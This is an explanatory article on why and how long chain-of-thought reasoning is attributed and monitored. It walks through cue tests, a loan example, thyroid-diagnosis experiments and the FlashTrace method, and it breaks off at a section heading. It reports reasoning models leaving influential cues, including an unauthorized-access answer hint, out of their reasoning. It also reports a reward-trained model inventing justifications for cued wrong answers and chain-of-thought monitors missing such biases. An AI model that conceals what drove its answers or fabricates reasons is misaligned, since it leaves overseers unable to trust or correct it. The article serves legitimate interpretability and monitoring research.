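# Why explaining long chain-of-thought reasoning matters for monitoring and trusting reasoning models

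## What is a long chain of thought, and what does it mean to explain one?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives a final answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini. People read the chain of thought to find errors, to decide whether to trust an answer and to watch for misbehaviour. Explaining a chain of thought means working out which parts of the prompt and which steps of the reasoning produced the answer, whether or not they appear in the text as reasons.

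### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model handles text in tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and by the estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* 100 of them make about 75 words of English. The model produces one token at a time. It takes in every token so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one, and a sampling step picks among them according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the cycle starts again. If the prompt consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the $i$-th token of the response comes from

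$$y_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every token depends on the whole prompt and everything the model has already written. The model picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer on another run. For this reason, researchers usually express influence as a change in probabilities.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you have time to add only one word between resets. You have to write down anything you want to keep. But the board may not show the sums you did in your head before writing a word, and an onlooker may misread your abbreviations. A language model works under the same constraint, since the text so far is all that one step passes to the next. (Models store some intermediate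 results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.) The written reasoning therefore helps produce the answer, but it can still be a poor record of how the model got there.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels the three segments of the full text I (the input, or prompt), T (the reasoning) and O (the output, or answer). In an invented example, a bank gives a reasoning model a loan application with three facts in the prompt: the applicant earns £30,000 a year, missed two card payments last year, and lives in a district called Eastfield. The model reasons in four sentences that the income covers the repayments with little to spare, that two missed payments in a year are a sign of strain, that the margin is too thin to absorb more strain, and that the bank should refuse. The answer is "Decline".

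Real chains of thought are much longer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 responses to hard mathematics questions from an open 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The average response had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or a little over 3,000 words. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

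The leading companies do not show customers that original text. OpenAI offers summaries. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and many recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for the summary. Outside researchers who want to edit or rerun the reasoning itself mostly have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

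### Three questions about one answer

Attribution means scoring each part of the prompt or the reasoning by how much it influenced a later step or the answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say that a part influences what the model writes if removing it would substantially change how likely the model is to write it. The parts can be single tokens, sentences or paragraphs.

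Someone who asks why the loan application failed may want to know which facts in the prompt mattered, such as the income, the missed payments or the district. They may also want to know which steps of the reasoning mattered, such as whether the sentence about the thin margin tipped the result. People often confuse these questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call answering the first context attribution and answering the second thought attribution. The two can give different results for the same piece of information. If we remove the sentence about income from the reasoning, the model may make the same point a line later, so the sentence scores near zero even though the income figure in the prompt matters a great deal.

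The reasons in the text may not be the ones that influenced the answer. No score can settle this alone, because it requires comparing what influenced the answer with what the text presents as influencing it. For example, Eastfield might raise the chance of a refusal without appearing anywhere in the reasoning. Asking the model afterwards why it declined doesn't help much, because the reply is also generated text. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), such text justifies the output but does not isolate the inputs behind it.

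Which of these questions is worth answering depends on who is asking. Developers want to repair failures. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested three attribution methods on 60 failures. Altering the text according to the scores corrected every failure with two of the methods and 96.7% of them with the third, plain gradients. A user such as the loan officer wants to check the answer, and can use high-scoring passages like citations instead of rereading a long file to see what the answer is based on. The applicant would want to know which fact to contest. Overseers, meaning auditors, regulators and a company's own safety staff, want to know whether anything influenced the decision that should not have. They may also use attribution to direct a monitor, which is a person or second model that watches for misbehaviour.

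### The families of attribution methods

The most direct method is to remove or change part of the text and rerun the model. For example, one could delete the missed payments from the loan prompt, rerun the model many times, and count how often it answers "Decline". Each deletion requires at least one more run, so testing every part of a long text takes many runs.

Gradient methods avoid the reruns by computing how sensitive the probability of the answer is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The result approximates the effect of removing the token, but computing it requires considerable memory.

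Other methods use attention and internal contributions. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The model produces them anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation, but the raw weights are unreliable. A model has many attention heads, each producing its own weights, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that some heads track the relevant parts of a text while others put their weight on seemingly unrelated parts. They used a set of trial deletions to learn how much to rely on each head, and the resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many deletions for every new case. Other methods in this family split the output of each layer of the model into the contributions of earlier tokens.

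People who access a model through a company's interface can use only the remove-and-rerun approach, because the company doesn't give them access to gradients or attention weights.

### Direct and total effects

A fact in the prompt can affect the answer both directly, when the model draws on the prompt as it writes the answer, and indirectly, through reasoning that the fact helped to shape. The total effect includes both. This distinction comes from the study of causation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the total effect as what an ordinary controlled experiment measures when the experimenter changes the cause, lets everything downstream respond and compares the outcomes. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the cause but holds the intermediate steps as they were.

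Suppose the bank runs its model many times in four versions, mixing prompts with and without the missed payments and reasoning from each kind of prompt. These are invented figures for how often the model declines:

| | Reasoning written with the missed payments in the prompt | Reasoning written without them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the prompt when the model answers | 90% | 40% |
| Missed payments deleted when the model answers | 85% | 30% |

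If we delete the missed payments from the prompt and let the model reason again from scratch, refusals fall from 90% to 30%, a total effect of 60 percentage points. If we delete them but keep the original reasoning, refusals fall only to 85%, a direct effect of 5 points. The direct effect is small because the reasoning already mentions the two missed payments, so deleting the line from the prompt removes little information. For the same reason, a method that scores only direct dependence will attribute the answer mostly to the reasoning and little to the prompt. Pan and colleagues observed this in a retrieval task, and methods for tracing an answer back to the prompt exist largely to avoid this problem.

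The arithmetic has a trap in it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply Pearl's definitions to a cue, a piece of prompt content that experimenters add to see whether it sways the model. Write $x$ for the prompt without the cue and $x_h$ for the prompt with it, $c$ and $c_h$ for the reasoning that each prompt leads to, and $p_h$ for the probability of the answer that the cue favours. Then

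$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

When the missed payments are the cue, the direct effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points, and the indirect effect, which travels through the reasoning, is 85 − 30 = 55. These add up to 65, more than the total effect of 60, because the prompt and the reasoning partly duplicate each other, so each adds less when the other is already there. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a definition that makes the two effects add up to the total. Under it, the indirect effect is the change due to the reasoning when the fact is present in the prompt, which here is 90 − 40 = 50. A statement such as "most of the effect went through the reasoning" is therefore clear only if the definition is given with it.

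Suppose that deleting the district, Eastfield, from the prompt and having the model reason afresh cuts refusals from 90% to 70%, while deleting it but keeping the original reasoning cuts them only to 89%. Nearly all of Eastfield's influence then passes through reasoning that never mentions it. Removing Eastfield makes the model more likely to write that the margin is thin but sufficient, rather than too thin. Zaman and Srivastava observed this pattern when they told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In their main experiments, part of the shift towards that answer still came through reasoning that did not mention the professor.

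Pearl illustrates direct effects with discrimination in hiring, where the court asks whether the employer would have done the same if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else, including qualifications, had been the same. That test should not be applied to a reasoning model, because qualifications belong to the applicant, whereas the reasoning is part of how the model reaches its decision. The model may therefore treat Eastfield residents worse even though the direct effect of the district is one point. Checking this requires the total effect of the district, with income and missed payments unchanged.

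An outsider can usually estimate that total effect by editing the prompt and rerunning the model many times. The direct effect is harder to estimate because this requires changing the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface discards stored reasoning when someone edits the text before it.

### Faithful, accurate and plausible

Papers use the word "faithfulness" for two properties. One is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The other is how well an attribution method's scores match the real effects of changing the scored parts, which is what Pan and colleagues mean when they call their method faithful. "Accuracy of an attribution" is a clearer name for the second property.

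Researchers check an attribution method's accuracy by perturbing the parts of the input it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces this procedure back to work on images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also delete parts at random, add up the scores of the parts that remain, and check whether those sums rank the deletions in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. An attribution can pass these tests even when the reasoning is unfaithful, as when it correctly gives Eastfield a high score but the text leaves Eastfield out. Faithful reasoning can also come with a wrong attribution, as when the text correctly gives the missed payments as the reason but a poor method puts its highest score on a comma. And a method can be accurate about direct effects but badly understate total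 ones, as in the bank's case, where the direct effect is 5 points and the total effect is 60.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper imagines a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge, because nothing in it would lead them to question it.

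Evidence that an explanation helps people does not show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model.

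Written reasoning is especially open to this confusion because it reads like an account of a process. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that arises in counting problems, by deriving each number from the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list does not explain how it does so. A program that added 10 to every number before writing it down, and subtracted 10 before using it, would work equally well but leave a misleading list. The example shows only that text can be necessary for an answer without describing how the answer was produced. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do anything so contrived.

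Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies and so will sometimes depart from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure this. Nobody can observe the true reasoning process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models.

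Researchers also disagree about omissions. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning which leaves out an influential cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few paragraphs of prose cannot list everything that went into a computation across a large network. This is a fair point about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model penalises Eastfield, because the auditor could not find out from the text whichever word is used.

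## Why is reading the reasoning not enough?

An auditor may read that the bank's model refused a loan because the margin was too thin, but can't tell whether the district also influenced the decision, because nobody has a list of what influenced the model. Researchers work around this by adding an influence themselves and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Models often leave it out, though how often varies widely between models and with how the researchers count.

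### The cue test

The researchers ask the model a question, usually multiple-choice, and record the answer. They then ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now switches to A, they conclude that the cue influenced it. They set aside the cases where the answer stays the same or moves to some other option. For the rest, a judge, which is usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the cue:

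$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the cued answer where the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

If 30 answers out of 100 switch to the cued option and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 12 of those, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 answers because the cue didn't affect them, so reasoning that leaves it out isn't omitting a reason for the answer.

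Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how they planted cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, or sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their explanations never mentioned them. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this result counts against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. However, the result is weaker evidence against this picture than it seems, because an unmentioned cue can also affect the answer through the reasoning, as in the invented Eastfield case.

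### Reasoning models and planted cues

In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of the cues were fairly neutral, such as the professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were meant to be more worrying. One was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with the answer and the choice of whether to use it. Across all types of cue, Claude mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. For the group that included the unauthorized-access cue, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the cue was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief.

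Anthropic also tried to raise the rate with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour it should learn. Rewarding an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments its reasoning mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Often it made up a justification for the wrong answer. In one example, a question about what raises the risk of cancer included a cue pointing to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish.

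Young repeated the cue test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine model families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which spans 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a cue in words, the model switched to the cued answer. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the cue in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

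R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in Anthropic's study. Young offers three likely reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the hosting service may have been running an updated version of R1, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second scoring of the same runs shows that what the judge accepts matters a great deal. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other first searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

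| What the cue told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

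The professor's row suggests that the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but presented the answer as their own working in more than four cases out of ten. Such reasoning is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the cue was there, but it misleads a reader who wants to know why the model chose A. Young (2026) argues in a companion paper that a single faithfulness percentage is not an objective property of a model.

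The figures in *Lie to Me* don't really support its claim that at least the ranking of models holds under both methods. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh under one method and first under the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, from the research institute AI2, drops from third to ninth. The ranking of cues is no more stable. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), cues that invoked an authority had the highest acknowledgement rate of seven types, at 71.8%.

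Some of the 10,276 answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the cue. Young ran each question once with each cue, and almost any change to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. A model that switches from the right answer to one of the three wrong ones at random will pick the cued one a third of the time. Its reasoning is then correct to leave out the cue, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

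People who see only the final answer learn much less than these rates suggest. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search on 10,506 cases where a cue had influenced the model, and in 55.4% of them it found the cue in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used cue-related words in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. The gap directly affects customers of companies that withhold the original reasoning.

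### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava regard such omissions as incomplete rather than unfaithful reasoning, and their experiments support this view. Much of the reasoning that failed the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of it in some models. When they let the models generate more text, the share that mentioned the cue rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They conclude that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This may hold for their tasks, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that reasoning that omitted the cue was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

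Another explanation for the omission, from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, is that statements in a chain of thought generally help the model reach its answer, and mentioning the professor may not. The post also argues that the cue often nudges the reasoning along the way, rather than making the model pick the cued answer first and invent reasons afterwards.

Both accounts make omission seem less sinister, but they fit better when a model works through a question and gives the professor's view slightly too much weight, because its reasoning is then incomplete. They fit less well when a model has learned that the cued answer earns the reward and produces a long argument for fish, because the reason it gives played little or no part in the choice.

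### Cues that arrive through tools

In most of these experiments, the cue is in the user's message. A model working as an agent can also be swayed by emails, notes and web pages that software tools fetch for it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, compared the effects of identical text delivered in the user's message and through tools. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue reveals the user's political leanings, sometimes in a plain summary and sometimes in raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer them.

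The judge looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than looking for a mention. All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated such a decision less often for raw material than for plain summaries.

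As a possible remedy, Gema and colleagues instructed models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer. They measured how often answers followed a cue without a stated decision to do so, comparing cues from tools with cues from users. The gap between the two rates narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues from users. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

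Gema and colleagues do not know why tools make a difference. Training may have taught models to treat tool output differently, or models may just report it in other words. Coincidence may also contribute, because each scenario has only two sides, and some of the 43% to 58% of answers that took the user's side might have done so without the cue. The researchers kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, which removes some of these coincidences but probably not all. If tool cues influence answers less than other cues do, coincidences will make up more of the tool cases, and models will seem to hide the influence of tools more often than they do.

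### Ordinary questions

Anthropic concedes that its scenarios were somewhat contrived, since people do not normally slip answers into their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, so that one answer had to be yes and the other no. A model that keeps answering no to both, with a plausible argument each time, cannot be following one consistent line of reasoning.

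Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200. In the paper's example of that answer, the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Neither text indicates that the order of the names affected the answer.

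The full experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions on matters such as the length of books and the release dates of films, with ten responses to each question from each of 15 models. Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points
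- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rates for reasoning models were much lower, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate is consistent with its failure to mention a cue in 75% of cases, because the cue test counts only answers that a known influence has changed, while the paired test counts every pair and can detect only a bias towards yes or no.

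Some of these pairs may arise because different wording leads the model to recall different facts, such as a different release date, and it then reasons faithfully from them. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not established whether the different facts lead to the different answers or the reverse. In the typical model, though, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with no change in the facts, which faulty recall cannot explain. Ambiguous questions could also account for some pairs. Stricter filtering lowered the rates from between 3.2% and 19.6% in earlier versions to the present figures, but the researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That could explain the tiny rates for reasoning models, but not the 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

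The same paper has examples from competition mathematics that go beyond omission. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination of the constraints had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. Its answer, $n = 1$, was correct, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a fresh conversation, it wrote that the deduction was invalid. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often.

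### When the model needs its reasoning

Using a cue like the professor's opinion takes almost no thought. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about Anthropic's study, points out that a model can do it within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write anything down. The commenter is more hopeful about reading the reasoning in harder cases, such as a model working out how to deceive its developers, where it would have to write out the steps. Anthropic likewise lists as a limitation that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, although the models mentioned cues less often on the harder ones.

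METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has evidence for the commenter's view. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes experiments in which models could solve problems only by using clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. This standard is easier to meet than the cue test, because the model doesn't have to acknowledge the clue as long as its reasoning shows that it used it. It may also be more relevant to somebody watching for misbehaviour.

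*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the general argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. They argued that the earlier failures came from tasks that models could do without writing anything, so the text could be a justification for an answer the models already had. They concluded that monitors can rely on the chain of thought when a task makes it necessary.

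Bürger and colleagues found an exception. A model may need its reasoning to reach the answer but not to take in one particular fact. For instance, it may have to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units in writing, while the patient's age can affect the diagnosis without any written step of its own. To test this, they gave models patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept the cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so it could not have had the answer ready in advance. Then they deleted one fact from the record and compared how often the model was right with the fact ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$), over at least a thousand runs each. The share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

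$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a hypothetical model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. In the real results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason. Simply restating the patient's details did not count, since models often copy these out at the start and then ignore them.

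Most of this influence went through the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact into the prompt without changing the reasoning. This direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The reasoning was therefore necessary, but someone reading it would still not have discovered the fact's influence.

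These results are compatible with METR's. When a clue takes several steps to decode, those steps appear in the reasoning, whereas a patient's sex can slightly bias many steps without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to devote enough consecutive steps to the matter being monitored, but they have not tested this, and their models had at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, reading the reasoning is a better way to catch an elaborate plan than a bias, so the bank's auditor, who is worried about Eastfield, has a harder job than someone looking for such a plan.

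### What drove the answer?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but they still want people to use it for monitoring. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Nostalgebraist defends chain of thought on the grounds that other ways of explaining models have similar problems with faithfulness and give less expressive explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues think the text is better for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. That seems right, because a visible error is a reason to distrust an answer, but the absence of one shows little when the text may leave out something that influenced the answer.

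The experiments show that this happens, but they cannot show what mattered in an ordinary case. The cue test works only because the researchers know what they planted, and a real loan application has no planted cue. Even with a planted cue, they learn that it changed the answer but not which sentences carried its influence. They can measure how much of the effect the reasoning carries as a whole by moving reasoning written with the cue to a prompt without it, but this doesn't identify the steps responsible. People who try to pick out the important steps by reading often misjudge them.

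The percentages also don't explain individual cases. Bürger and colleagues know that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but not which ones. A patient could not learn from any of these studies what influenced their own diagnosis or which reasoning steps led to it.

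## How can an answer be traced through the reasoning back to the prompt?

Unlike the cue experiments, attribution can start from one particular answer. An analyst takes the text the model wrote and scores every token before the answer for its influence on the answer. With a reasoning model, the highest-scoring tokens are usually in the reasoning itself. The rejected loan applicant would learn that the bank's model wrote "Decline" because it had just written that the bank should refuse. A useful attribution has to continue back through the reasoning to the facts in the prompt.

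### How the reasoning absorbs the scores

Pan and colleagues measured the problem on a puzzle with a known solution. One line of the prompt sets a variable to some value, another line sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on, with unrelated text in between. The model has to follow the value along this chain, so an attribution method should find the lines in the chain. Qwen3-8B got the answer right both with and without reasoning first. But when it reasoned first, the prompt's share of the total score fell from 19% to 7%, and most of the rest went to the reasoning.

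The scores that did reach the prompt also became less useful. Pan and colleagues use a recovery rate, which is the share of the relevant tokens that appear among the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{relevant tokens in the top 10\%}}{\text{all relevant tokens}}$$

The share of the lines that mattered recovered using the scores fell from 26% to 9% once the model reasoned. This is no better than chance, since picking a tenth of the prompt at random would recover about 10% on average.

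These figures come from a single example, and the paper is unclear about which method produced them. According to the main text, it was AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through the model's layers, but according to the appendix, the recovery figures come from a method that deletes text. The pattern still holds in larger tests on four versions of the puzzle, where none of five established methods recovered more than about 25% of the relevant tokens.

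This doesn't make the methods wrong. They score direct effects, and most of the prompt's influence reaches the answer through the reasoning, as in the bank's case. But people rarely want to know about direct effects. In an example from Pan and colleagues, someone checking a mathematical proof wants to know which condition in the problem led to the result, and learns little from being pointed to the previous line.

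The natural remedy is to repeat the attribution, first scoring the reasoning for its influence on the answer and then scoring the prompt for its influence on the reasoning. This is slow because standard methods explain one token at a time, and each explanation scores all the text before that token. If the reasoning has $M$ tokens and the full text has $N$, the work grows as $M \times N$. A 5,000-token chain of thought contains about 12.5 million pairs of an earlier and a later token. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients, a gradient method, can take more than ten hours to explain a text of that length.

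### Scoring a whole span at once

Pan and colleagues published a faster method, FlashTrace, in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It uses the model's internal values, so it needs open weights.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates the vector in each of its layers. The updated vector $y_i$ for token $i$ is a sum:

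$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h h_i^h + m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector as it entered the layer, $h_i^h$ is what attention head $h$ adds from the text so far, and $m_i$ comes from a part of the layer that processes each token separately. Each head's output is again a sum, with one term $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ for every token $j$ available to the head. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ holds the information that token $j$ can contribute.

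Since the layer adds everything up, FlashTrace can estimate how much one contribution $z$ matters by subtracting it and checking how much smaller the result is. It takes this proximity measure from earlier work:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big)$$

The bars mean "add up the sizes of all the numbers, ignoring minus signs". For example, the vector $y = (5, 1)$ has size 6. Suppose it is the sum of $a = (4, 2)$ and $b = (1, -1)$. Removing $a$ leaves $(1, -1)$, which has size 2, so $a$ scores 4. Removing $b$ leaves $(4, 2)$, which still has size 6, so $b$ scores 0 even though it changed both numbers. The measure is rough. Pan and colleagues say that it captures how much information a token passes on, not its causal effect, and they test separately whether high scores predict what happens when they remove the token. You also can't tell from a high score whether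 a fact counted for or against the answer.

To explain a span of many tokens, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and treats the sum as a single target. It does the same with the contributions. The total that token $j$ contributes to a span $S$ through one attention head is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The value vector can move outside the sum because it depends only on token $j$, so it is the same for every token in the span. Suppose three answer tokens attend to the word "missed" in the loan prompt with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A token-by-token method would multiply the value vector by each weight and compare thousands of numbers three times. FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the vector by 0.6 once. It still has to add up $M \times N$ single numbers, but that is quick. The slow operations on whole vectors happen once for each earlier token,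 however long the span is.

The saving makes the method somewhat less precise, because it compares each contribution with the span's combined vector, which may give a different result from scoring every token separately and averaging the scores.

### Carrying the scores back to the prompt

A single pass of this kind still assigns most of the score to the reasoning. FlashTrace therefore makes a second pass with the reasoning as its target, and weights each reasoning token by its score from the first pass, so a digression that the answer didn't draw on counts for almost nothing. These weights are also single numbers, so the value vector can still be factored out of the sum, and the second pass takes about as much computation as the first.

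The last step combines the passes. Let $w^{(k)}$ be the scores that pass $k$ gives to the tokens of the prompt, counting from zero, and let $\rho_k$ be the share of that pass's score that lands on the reasoning. Then

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Each pass counts only for the share of the score that earlier passes left unexplained. Here are some invented numbers for the loan application:

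| | Fact A: income | Fact B: missed payments | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, explaining the answer | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Second pass, explaining the reasoning | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.05 = **0.105** | 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.35 = **0.355** | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 not yet traced |

After one pass, the income seems to matter more than the missed payments. After two passes, the missed payments matter more than three times as much as the income, because the sentences that led to the refusal drew heavily on them. More than half of the score is still on the reasoning, and a third pass would distribute some of it. Pan and colleagues stop after two passes because further passes made little difference in their tests.

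The combined score is closer to a total effect than the first-pass score is, but it still isn't one. FlashTrace works on the one text that the model wrote and multiplies shares along the way, as if influence passed along in fixed proportions. It doesn't show what the model would have written without the missed payments. That takes resampling, which means letting the model continue many times from a chosen point. The trace can give a factor like Eastfield a high score even if the reasoning never mentions the district, because the score depends on what the model drew on rather than what it said. But if the district's only effect was to change one phrase from "thin but sufficient" to "too thin", the shares may badly understate how much it mattered.

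### How well FlashTrace finds the relevant facts

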